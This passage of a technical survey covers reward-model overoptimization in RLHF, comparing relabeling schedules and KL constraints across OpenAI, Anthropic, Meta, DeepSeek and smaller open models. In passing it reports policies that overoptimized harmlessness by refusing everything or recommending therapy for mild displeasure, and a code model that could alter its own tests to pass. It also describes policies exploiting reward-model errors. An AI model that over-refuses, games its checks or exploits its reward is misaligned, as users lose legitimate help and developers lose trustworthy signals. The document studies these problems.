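For simplicity, they assume that the coefficients α and β stay the same in every round and that the distances d add up across rounds. They expect the formula to hold only up to some maximum number of rounds, because the single-round curve should stop holding over very short distances.

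With the earlier invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.35, the gain from a single round peaks at 2.24, when d = 6.4 (41 nats). Splitting the same distance into two rounds adds 0.35 · 6.4 · ln 2, or about 1.55, which raises the gain to 3.8.

A developer who relabels can also move the policy further. Setting the slope of the formula to zero gives a peak at d = k · exp(α/β − 1), which is k times the best distance for one round. The gain at that peak is βd, so it also grows in proportion to k. Each round reaches its own peak and adds another 2.24 to the gain.

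| Rounds | Gain at 41 nats | KL divergence at the new peak (nats) | Gain at the new peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.24 | 41 | 2.24 |
| 2 | 3.80 | 164 | 4.48 |
| 3 | 4.70 | 369 | 6.73 |
| 4 | 5.35 | 656 | 8.97 |

The assumption of constant coefficients requires each new reward model to be as accurate around the current policy as the first one was around the reference policy. If that takes the same number of labels every time, k rounds need k times as many labels, and the predicted gain grows in proportion to the total number of labels. The ceiling for labels from the reference policy grows only with √(ln M).

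Gains are unlikely to keep growing in proportion to the number of rounds. Even at a fixed 41 nats, the formula predicts a gain above the σ√(2K) ceiling with more than 20 rounds. Wolf and colleagues ran four rounds and saw gains mostly disappear after the third, whereas the formula predicts that the fourth adds as much as the first.

But their experiment isn't a clean test of the formula. When every round restarted from the original policy, the distances did not accumulate across rounds. The runs that continued from the latest policy are closer to Gao's assumptions, but some of them had already overoptimized in the first round, and Gao's formula predicts no gain from further rounds in that case. In the example, a round that moves the policy 400 nats loses 0.97 points, and each further round of the same length loses another 0.97.

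A plateau could also occur because the policy's outputs become less varied. The possible gain in each round is proportional to the spread of gold rewards among those outputs, and training tends to make them more alike. If the spread and the gains both halved every round, four rounds would total 4.2 instead of 9.0, and the fourth would contribute only 0.3. Nobody has measured how quickly α and β change between rounds, so this is only one possible explanation.

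### How many old labels a fresh one replaces

Tang, Chen and He (2026), in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, bound the gap between a policy's measured proxy performance and its true performance, with the KL penalty included in both. One part of the gap comes from testing on a limited number of prompts and outputs. Another comes from clipping extreme values in the estimate of the KL penalty, a common way to stabilize training. The part that depends on expert labels is at most

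√(coverage coefficient · L)

where L is the reward model's mean squared error on the labeled distribution. This has the same form as the bound given earlier with chi-squared divergence.

More labels of any relevant kind can reduce L, and labels on outputs closer to the current policy's reduce the coverage coefficient. The coefficient also depends on the prompts, so if users ask about different things than the labeled prompts cover, labeling fresh outputs to the old prompts removes only part of the mismatch. Tang and colleagues derive rules for dividing computation between prompts and outputs per prompt, but they say they have no such rule for the number of labels. Developers also can't readily measure L, because comparisons don't reveal the true scores.

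If we also assume that L falls in proportion to the number of labels, a policy with a coverage coefficient of 8 needs roughly eight times as many old labels as it would fresh ones to get the same bound, because labels on its own outputs have a coefficient of 1. In the three-answer example, this ratio changes quickly as the policy moves.

| Policy | KL divergence (nats) | Old labels needed to match one fresh label |
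|---|---|---|
| Penalty β = 1 | 0.02 | 1.05 |
| Penalty β = 0.5 | 0.12 | 1.4 |
| Penalty β = 0.25 | 0.92 | 8 |
| Trained policy from the first table | 2.9 | 49 |

The coverage coefficient is at least e^KL, so each additional nat of KL divergence multiplies this minimum by about 2.7. In the formula of Aouad and colleagues, supporting one more nat also takes about 2.7 times as many labels. At 10 nats, a fresh label would be worth at least 22,000 old ones.

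Real exchange rates are far from that. Asghari and colleagues found a ratio of about ten, partly because they chose informative pairs. On the simple style tasks of Ziegler and colleagues, fresh labels had no clear advantage even after 10 nats. But the rate can also be infinite, because L eventually stops falling if the reward model can't express the experts' judgment.

### Short moves with fresh labels

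The number of old labels needed rises steeply as the policy moves away from the one that produced the labeled answers, so a developer can use far fewer labels by moving in short steps and relabeling after each one. Suppose the experts in the example liked long answers, so C was the best, and the developer wanted the policy to produce C 60% of the time. As shown earlier, a penalty with β = 0.5 reaches that target in three rounds if the reference policy is reset to the current policy after each round. Each time, new labels on the current policy's answers confirm that the reward model is still accurate.

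| Round | Share of C before | Share of C after | Movement (nats) | Coverage coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 6% | 0.12 | 1.4 |
| 2 | 6% | 26% | 0.28 | 1.8 |
| 3 | 26% | 60% | 0.30 | 1.7 |
| All at once | 1% | 60% | 2.5 | 37 |

Suppose the developer wants the reward model to be as accurate on each new policy as 1,000 labels would make it on the policy they came from. By the same rough rule, the three rounds need 1,400, 1,800 and 1,700 labels, or 4,900 in total. Making the whole move using only labels from the original policy would take 37,000.

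This saving depends on the constraint. Without it, the first round would take the policy all the way to C, far outside what the first 1,400 labels cover. The constraint also protects the developer if the reward model is wrong. In the original version of the example, where the experts find C bloated, the policy after the first round still has a higher gold reward than the reference policy (0.14 against 0.08). C now appears in about 11% of the policy's pairs, up from 2%, so a second batch of 1,800 labels would include about 200 comparisons that show how much the experts dislike C.

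Fresh labels make the next step possible. If the developer moved the reference policy without them, the coverage coefficient would still rise to 37.

The steps can't become arbitrarily short, because a reward model needs a minimum number of labels to be useful. If that minimum were 2,000 comparisons, as in Gao's setup, a budget of 20,000 would be enough for ten rounds with a reward model trained only on the newest labels. Pooling the labels from all rounds would allow smaller batches after the first, as long as each batch had enough comparisons of the new outputs to correct the reward model's mistakes about them.

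## How developers have combined labels and constraints

The developers who have described their training in the most detail used both relabeling and policy constraints, but differed in how often they collected new labels and how tightly they constrained the policy. Most of them changed the labels, the constraint and other training data at the same time, so we can tell from a good final model that the combination worked, but not how much each part contributed. A few side experiments did change one thing at a time.

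### Batched labels and a looser penalty

OpenAI had found continuous labeling hard to manage in its 2019 experiment. For its 2020 summarization project, Stiennon and colleagues instead sent labelers large batches of comparisons and trained each new reward model on all the labels collected so far. They chose which policies to sample based on what seemed best at the time, without a systematic plan. Their appendix lists the policies behind every comparison, so readers can add up the counts to find how many labels were available for each policy they trained.

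| Labels behind the reward model | Policy size (parameters) | β | KL divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,800 | 1.3 billion | 0.35 | 1.8 |
| 47,100 | 1.3 billion | 0.10 | 3.8 |
| 47,100 | 1.3 billion | 0.07 | 9.4 |
| 47,100 | 1.3 billion | 0.05 | 19 |
| 64,700 | 1.3 billion | 0.05 | 18 |
| 64,700 | 6.7 billion | 0.05 | 14 |

The divergence rises steeply as β falls. If proxy rewards follow a normal distribution with standard deviation s, the formula for π* gives a divergence of s²/(2β²), so halving β should quadruple it. In these runs, lowering β from 0.10 to 0.05 multiplied the divergence by five.

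The last batch added about 17,600 labels. More than two thirds of them involved a policy that PPO had trained against the previous reward model, and over 8,000 compared two outputs of a single policy at 9.4 or 19 nats from the reference policy. The final policies stopped at 18 and 14 nats, so labelers had already judged outputs at about those distances. Outputs at the same distance can still differ, because a new reward model can have different weaknesses. In the final dataset, 63% of comparisons still involved only human-written summaries and models that had never trained against a reward model.

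Labels on the trained policy's outputs were also less reliable. Researchers agreed with one another about 80% of the time on the easiest comparisons, between a supervised model's summary and a human-written one. They agreed about 65% of the time on the hardest, between two summaries from the same PPO policy. Suppose each person is right with probability p and their errors are independent. They then agree with probability a = p² + (1 − p)², so (2p − 1)² = 2a − 1. The number of labels needed grows as 1/(2p − 1)², as noted earlier, so the hardest comparisons require about twice as many labels as the easiest. The final reward models predicted labelers' choices between the trained policies' summaries 62% of the time, close to the researchers' own rate of agreement.

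To keep quality high, the researchers answered labelers' questions in a shared chat room, held office hours and dismissed the weakest workers. Most batches also included comparisons between the supervised model's summaries and human-written ones. Because these two sources stayed fixed, a change in how often labelers preferred one to the other would have meant that their standards were drifting, but the rate stayed constant within noise.

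The researchers usually collected one label per comparison. A vote among three labelers raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%. If we treat that agreement as accuracy, three labels on different comparisons provide about twice as much information as three labels on the same comparison.

Stiennon and colleagues used the KL penalty for the same reasons as Ziegler and colleagues. After an adjustment for length, labelers preferred the larger policy's summaries to human-written ones about 65% of the time. The project took thousands of labeler hours. The researchers did not run a comparison using the same number of labels, all on summaries from the supervised models, so the benefit of the later batches is unknown.

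### Protecting skills that the penalty missed

OpenAI next applied this approach to general instructions. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes InstructGPT, which OpenAI trained from GPT-3 with about 40 contractors as labelers. For each of 33,000 prompts, a labeler ranked between four and nine responses. A ranking of nine responses yields 36 pairs but only nine different outputs. When the researchers shuffled all the pairs together, the reward model overfitted in a single pass through the data. They solved this by processing all the pairs from a prompt together.

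Ouyang and colleagues combined partly fresh labels with a KL penalty. They note that developers can repeat labeling and policy training indefinitely, but most of their own comparisons came from supervised policies and only some from PPO policies. They applied the penalty at every token to limit overoptimization.

Training with this penalty still made the model worse than GPT-3 on several public benchmarks, including reading comprehension and translation from French. The researchers compared two remedies. Increasing β substantially lowered the reward model's score and never fully restored performance on the two reading benchmarks they used for this test. Measuring the penalty from GPT-3 instead of the supervised model gave similar results. The other remedy mixed ordinary pretraining text into the updates by adding this term to the objective:

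γ · average of ln π(x) over pretraining text

A suitable γ reversed the declines on both reading benchmarks with little reduction in reward. In the final models, the mix reduced every benchmark decline, but the models still trailed GPT-3 on some benchmarks, including translation.

The added term is also a policy constraint. If D is the distribution of pretraining text, raising the average of ln π over that text lowers KL(D‖π), because KL(D‖π) equals a constant minus that average. In experiments by Shenfeld and colleagues, the KL divergence in this direction best predicted forgetting. The ordinary penalty is computed only on responses to the training prompts, which here came from OpenAI's customers, so a policy can lose the ability to translate without being penalized. A developer may therefore need one constraint to stay within the reward model's coverage and another to protect skills that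 the training prompts don't use.

Labelers preferred the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT to GPT-3 in 85% of comparisons. Adding pretraining text made little difference to their preferences. Other labelers, who had provided no training data, had similar preferences.

### Weekly labels and almost no penalty

Anthropic refreshed its labels more often and barely penalized the policy for moving away from its starting point. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, had crowdworkers talk with Anthropic's models and choose between two replies at each turn. Roughly 20 workers supplied about 80% of the data. The researchers selected workers mainly for the quality of their dialogues and did not filter them by how often they agreed with the researchers' choices, which was only about 63% of the time.

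Labels for helpfulness came from increasingly optimized policies.

| Source of the replies | Helpfulness comparisons | Final reward model's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Language model trained to imitate a prompted assistant | 44,000 | 74% |
| Best-of-n, usually with n = 16 | 52,000 | 70% |
| Policies trained by reinforcement learning, updated about weekly for five weeks | 22,000 | 67% |

Each week, the researchers trained the best policy they could and had crowdworkers compare its replies. They then mixed the new labels with the old ones and trained a new reward model and a new policy. Because reinforcement learning reduces the variety of a policy's replies, they offered crowdworkers several versions of the policy at once, from different weeks and different points in training.

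They refreshed the labels because their reward models became less reliable at high scores, which they attributed to a shortage of data. Most labeled replies were mediocre, so the reward model had few examples of what separates a good reply from an excellent one. A policy trained to score highly produces the missing examples. Labeling them helps only up to a point. In the table, the final reward model was still least accurate on the best replies, which are harder to tell apart, even though it had trained on all three kinds of data.

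The KL penalty had a weight of 0.001, a fiftieth of what Stiennon and colleagues used in their final runs. The policy usually moved less than 100 nats, so the penalty subtracted less than 0.1 points from the reward. On this reward scale, a 0.1-point advantage raises the predicted chance that a person prefers a reply from 50% to 52.5%. Bai and colleagues suggest that the penalty might have been unnecessary. PPO's cap on each update and the length of the run were probably the main limits on how far the policy moved.

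Bai and colleagues also found that reward rose roughly in proportion to √KL for much of training. For small policy changes, reward changes in proportion to the size of the change, while KL divergence changes with the square of that size. They guessed that this square-root relationship might be an upper limit on the reward attainable at a given divergence. The σ√(2K) ceiling from earlier also grows with the square root of the divergence.

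### A robustness test without new labels

To estimate how far they could trust a reward model without paying for more comparisons, Bai and colleagues split their labels in half and trained a reward model on each half. They then trained a policy against one reward model and scored its outputs with both. The two scores agreed closely up to about 150,000 training samples. After that, the reward model used in training gave higher scores than the other, a sign that the policy was exploiting errors specific to that model. Larger reward models were less prone to this than smaller ones.

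Like other checks based on agreement between reward models, this test misses errors that both models share, as Bai and colleagues acknowledge.

Crowdworkers provided a more direct check by comparing versions of the policy from different points in training. The policies improved, but crowdworkers' preferences did not match the reward models' predictions. Bai and colleagues attribute a significant part of this mismatch to the change in the policy's outputs.

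### When the labels show only what to avoid

Earlier in the Anthropic project, many policies gave the same exaggerated response to any sensitive question, such as recommending therapy when a user expressed mild displeasure. Bai and colleagues traced this to how they had collected harm labels. Crowdworkers tried to provoke harmful replies and chose the more harmful of two, and the conversation continued from that reply. The data therefore contained many bad replies and almost no thoughtful ones, such as an explanation of why a request is dangerous.

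A policy can score well on harmlessness by refusing everything. One policy's harmlessness scores rose to the upper edge of the labeled range, where there were few labels, while its helpfulness scores stayed well within range. It had overoptimized harmlessness and probably underoptimized helpfulness, so no single limit on KL divergence would have suited both objectives.

More labels of the same kind would not have supplied the missing examples. The researchers partly solved the problem by training on a larger share of helpfulness prompts, and planned to have crowdworkers choose the best reply in future.

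### Successive batches at Meta

*Llama 2* (2023), Meta's paper on its open chat models, cites loss of coverage as the reason for relabeling. Meta therefore collected comparisons of the latest models' outputs before each new round of tuning. The labels arrived in weekly batches and eventually numbered more than 1.4 million. At the earlier estimate of $8.75 in expert pay per comparison, that many would cost about $12 million.

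Annotators wrote a prompt and compared replies from two versions of the model, which added variety. They also rated how much better the chosen reply was. Meta held out 1,000 comparisons from each batch, enough to estimate accuracy on recent outputs to within about 3 percentage points. Across these tests, the helpfulness reward model predicted 63% of annotators' helpfulness choices. It was right 81% of the time when annotators considered one reply significantly better and 55% when they saw almost no difference. Accuracy was still improving as Meta collected more labels.

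The first four of five versions used only rejection sampling. The largest model generated K answers to each prompt, the reward model picked the best, and the policy learned to imitate those answers. The fifth version added PPO after rejection sampling. Smaller models learned from the largest model's selected answers.

Rejection sampling limits how far the policy moves in a round, but the movement accumulates because each round samples from the latest model. Suppose K is 10, fine-tuning reproduces best-of-10 exactly, and the reward model doesn't change. One round then moves the policy 1.4 nats. Four rounds are equivalent to best-of-10,000, which moves it 8.2 nats and can make an output 10,000 times as common.

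The third version became worse at some tasks, such as writing rhyming poems, because it learned only from answers sampled from the second. Meta then added the best answers from all earlier versions to the training data, and reports considerable improvement without giving figures. Old outputs were therefore useful for training the policy as well as the reward model.

For Llama 3, Meta replaced PPO with DPO. According to the review *LLMs4All* (2025), Meta found that DPO needed less computation for large models and performed better. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes six rounds of training, each with new human annotations. The reward model trained on all the preference labels, while DPO used only the latest batches. This division makes sense because older labels help a reward model keep scoring old mistakes correctly, while DPO benefits from labeled pairs that resemble the policy's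 current outputs.

Some of the new labels were on outputs from models other than the policy. For programming, Meta trained a specialist model on additional code and used it to collect human annotations in later rounds. It did the same for languages other than English. Such labels cover outputs that the policy might produce after further improvement. In the theory of Huang and colleagues, the guarantee requires coverage of a good target policy, so labels on a stronger model's outputs can be useful even if the current policy rarely produces such outputs.

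Meta considered it largely impractical for people to annotate very long documents, so it relied mainly on synthetic examples of long-document tasks. Its preference training, DPO, used only short texts but did not harm performance on long ones if the model already handled them well. Meta suspects this was because DPO ran for fewer steps than supervised fine-tuning. If so, the short training run acted as a constraint that preserved a skill the preference labels did not cover.

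Meta also used programs to check code. Training the largest Llama 3 model on its own unverified answers did not help and could make it worse. Meta then ran the generated code, returned any errors to the model and kept only solutions that passed every check. About 20% of the solutions were wrong at first but passed after the model corrected them. These checks had a weakness too, because the model could change its own tests as well as the solution.

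### Learned rewards in the final stage

The Chinese company DeepSeek reduced the problem in its reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 by using learned rewards for less of the training. According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), DeepSeek trained the model's predecessor, R1-Zero, entirely on rewards from fixed rules, which checked whether answers were correct and followed the required format. R1-Zero reasoned well, but the paper *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that R1-Zero's text was hard to read and mixed languages.

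DeepSeek therefore trained the full model in several stages. It started with supervised training on thousands of conversational examples, followed by reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks with rule-based rewards. It then sampled many outputs and combined the best with other data, about 800,000 examples in all, for another round of supervised training. The last stage was reinforcement learning on general requests as well as reasoning, and only this stage used learned preference rewards.

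The survey argues that learned rewards became feasible only once the earlier stages had made the model's reasoning robust. This is an interpretation, since DeepSeek-R1's sequence of stages was not an experiment on when to introduce learned rewards. Introducing them late gives the policy less time to exploit the reward model. But by then the policy has moved far from the pretrained model, so preference labels on the pretrained model's outputs might not cover the new outputs well.

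Developers still need learned rewards for tasks that no program can check. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) lists three current sources of reward: programs that verify an answer, language models that grade it against a rubric, and reward models trained on preferences. The paper uses preference-trained reward models for open-ended tasks.

### Smaller open models and existing preference data

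Some developers of smaller models rely on a DPO constraint and existing preference data. *BitNet b1.58 2B4T Technical Report* (2025) describes two passes through public preference datasets with β = 0.1. Its developers reported, as a qualitative observation, no significant loss of core abilities. Using existing data saves the cost of new labels, but the answers in those datasets came from other models and may differ from the new policy's own.

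As a compromise, a preference dataset can mix old and new outputs. The developers of Tülu, a family of open models, built a dataset this way, and *Fixing It in Post* (2025) reused it to compare training data. Following the Tülu recipe, the study set β to 5. It also used a version of DPO that divides each output's log density ratio by the output's length, so for a 200-token answer, a β of 5 has the same effect as 0.025 in ordinary DPO. That is a weaker constraint than BitNet's β of 0.1. The two settings are equivalent for a 50-token answer.

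*LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026) also describes DPO after supervised training. Its developers built separate preference datasets for their models with 8 billion and 32 billion parameters. This can improve coverage if each dataset contains answers similar to those its model generates.

### The main programs compared

| Program | Source of labels or rewards | Refresh | Constraint | Reason given | Result |
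|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI summaries, 2020 | Trained contractors | Large batches, all labels pooled | KL penalty, β = 0.05 in the final runs | Better label quality; outputs familiar to the reward model | Preferred to human-written summaries |
| InstructGPT, 2022 | About 40 contractors | Mostly supervised policies, some PPO policies | KL penalty and pretraining text | Limit overoptimization; recover benchmark performance | Preferred to GPT-3 in 85% of comparisons |
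| Anthropic assistant, 2022 | Crowdworkers | About weekly for five weeks, labels pooled | KL penalty, β = 0.001 | Shortage of labels at high scores | Preferred to versions without weekly labels |
| Llama 2, 2023 | Human annotators | Weekly batches | Best of K answers, with PPO added later | Reward models lose accuracy on new outputs | Improved overall, but one version lost some skills |
| Llama 3, 2024 | Human annotators, with programs checking code | Six rounds | DPO on the latest batches | DPO needed less computation than PPO and performed better | Short preference examples did not harm long-document skills |
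| DeepSeek-R1, 2025 | Fixed rules, then learned preference rewards | None needed for rule-based rewards | Learned rewards only in the last stage | Establish reasoning first, according to the survey | Rule-based rewards alone gave strong reasoning but poor readability |

All four programs that relied mainly on learned rewards also collected some labels on outputs of later policies. They varied more in how tightly they constrained the policy. OpenAI and Anthropic used penalties that differed by a factor of 50, and both obtained policies that people preferred to the starting model.

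The same cycle has worked for agents. *Improving Multimodal Interactive Agents with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) describes two rounds in which people asked an agent to build towers and judged its behavior. The researchers trained the first reward model on 55,000 episodes with an agent that had learned by imitation. They trained the second on those episodes plus new ones with the improved agent.

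### Controlled comparisons

In Anthropic's main comparison, the policy with weekly labels did better, but it also had about 20% more data and better training settings. Bai and colleagues therefore ran a fairer test. They trained one reward model on 44,000 comparisons of the original model's replies, and another on 44,000 comparisons split equally among replies from the original model, best-of-n and the weekly policies. They then trained a 52-billion-parameter policy against each reward model, with identical settings. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the policy trained with the mixed labels.

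This is good evidence that newer labels can be more useful than the same number of old ones. Freshness may not explain the whole result, since the mixed dataset also drew on a greater variety of models. Bai and colleagues also think their crowdworkers probably improved during the project, so the later labels may have been more accurate. The test compared one training run of each kind.

When Ouyang and colleagues tested pretraining text, they instead changed the constraint and kept the labels the same. Stiennon and colleagues had done the same earlier when they varied the KL penalty. None of these experiments varied labels and constraints together, so they cannot show how the value of fresh labels depends on the strength of the constraint.

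Such a test would need at least four runs, with old and fresh labels each tried under a weak and a strong penalty. The formula that Gao and colleagues proposed for several rounds predicts that the benefit of a second round grows in proportion to √KL. In the earlier example, that benefit was 1.55 points for a policy that moved 41 nats, but it would be only 0.49 for one that moved 4. Fresh labels should therefore help about three times as much under the looser constraint.
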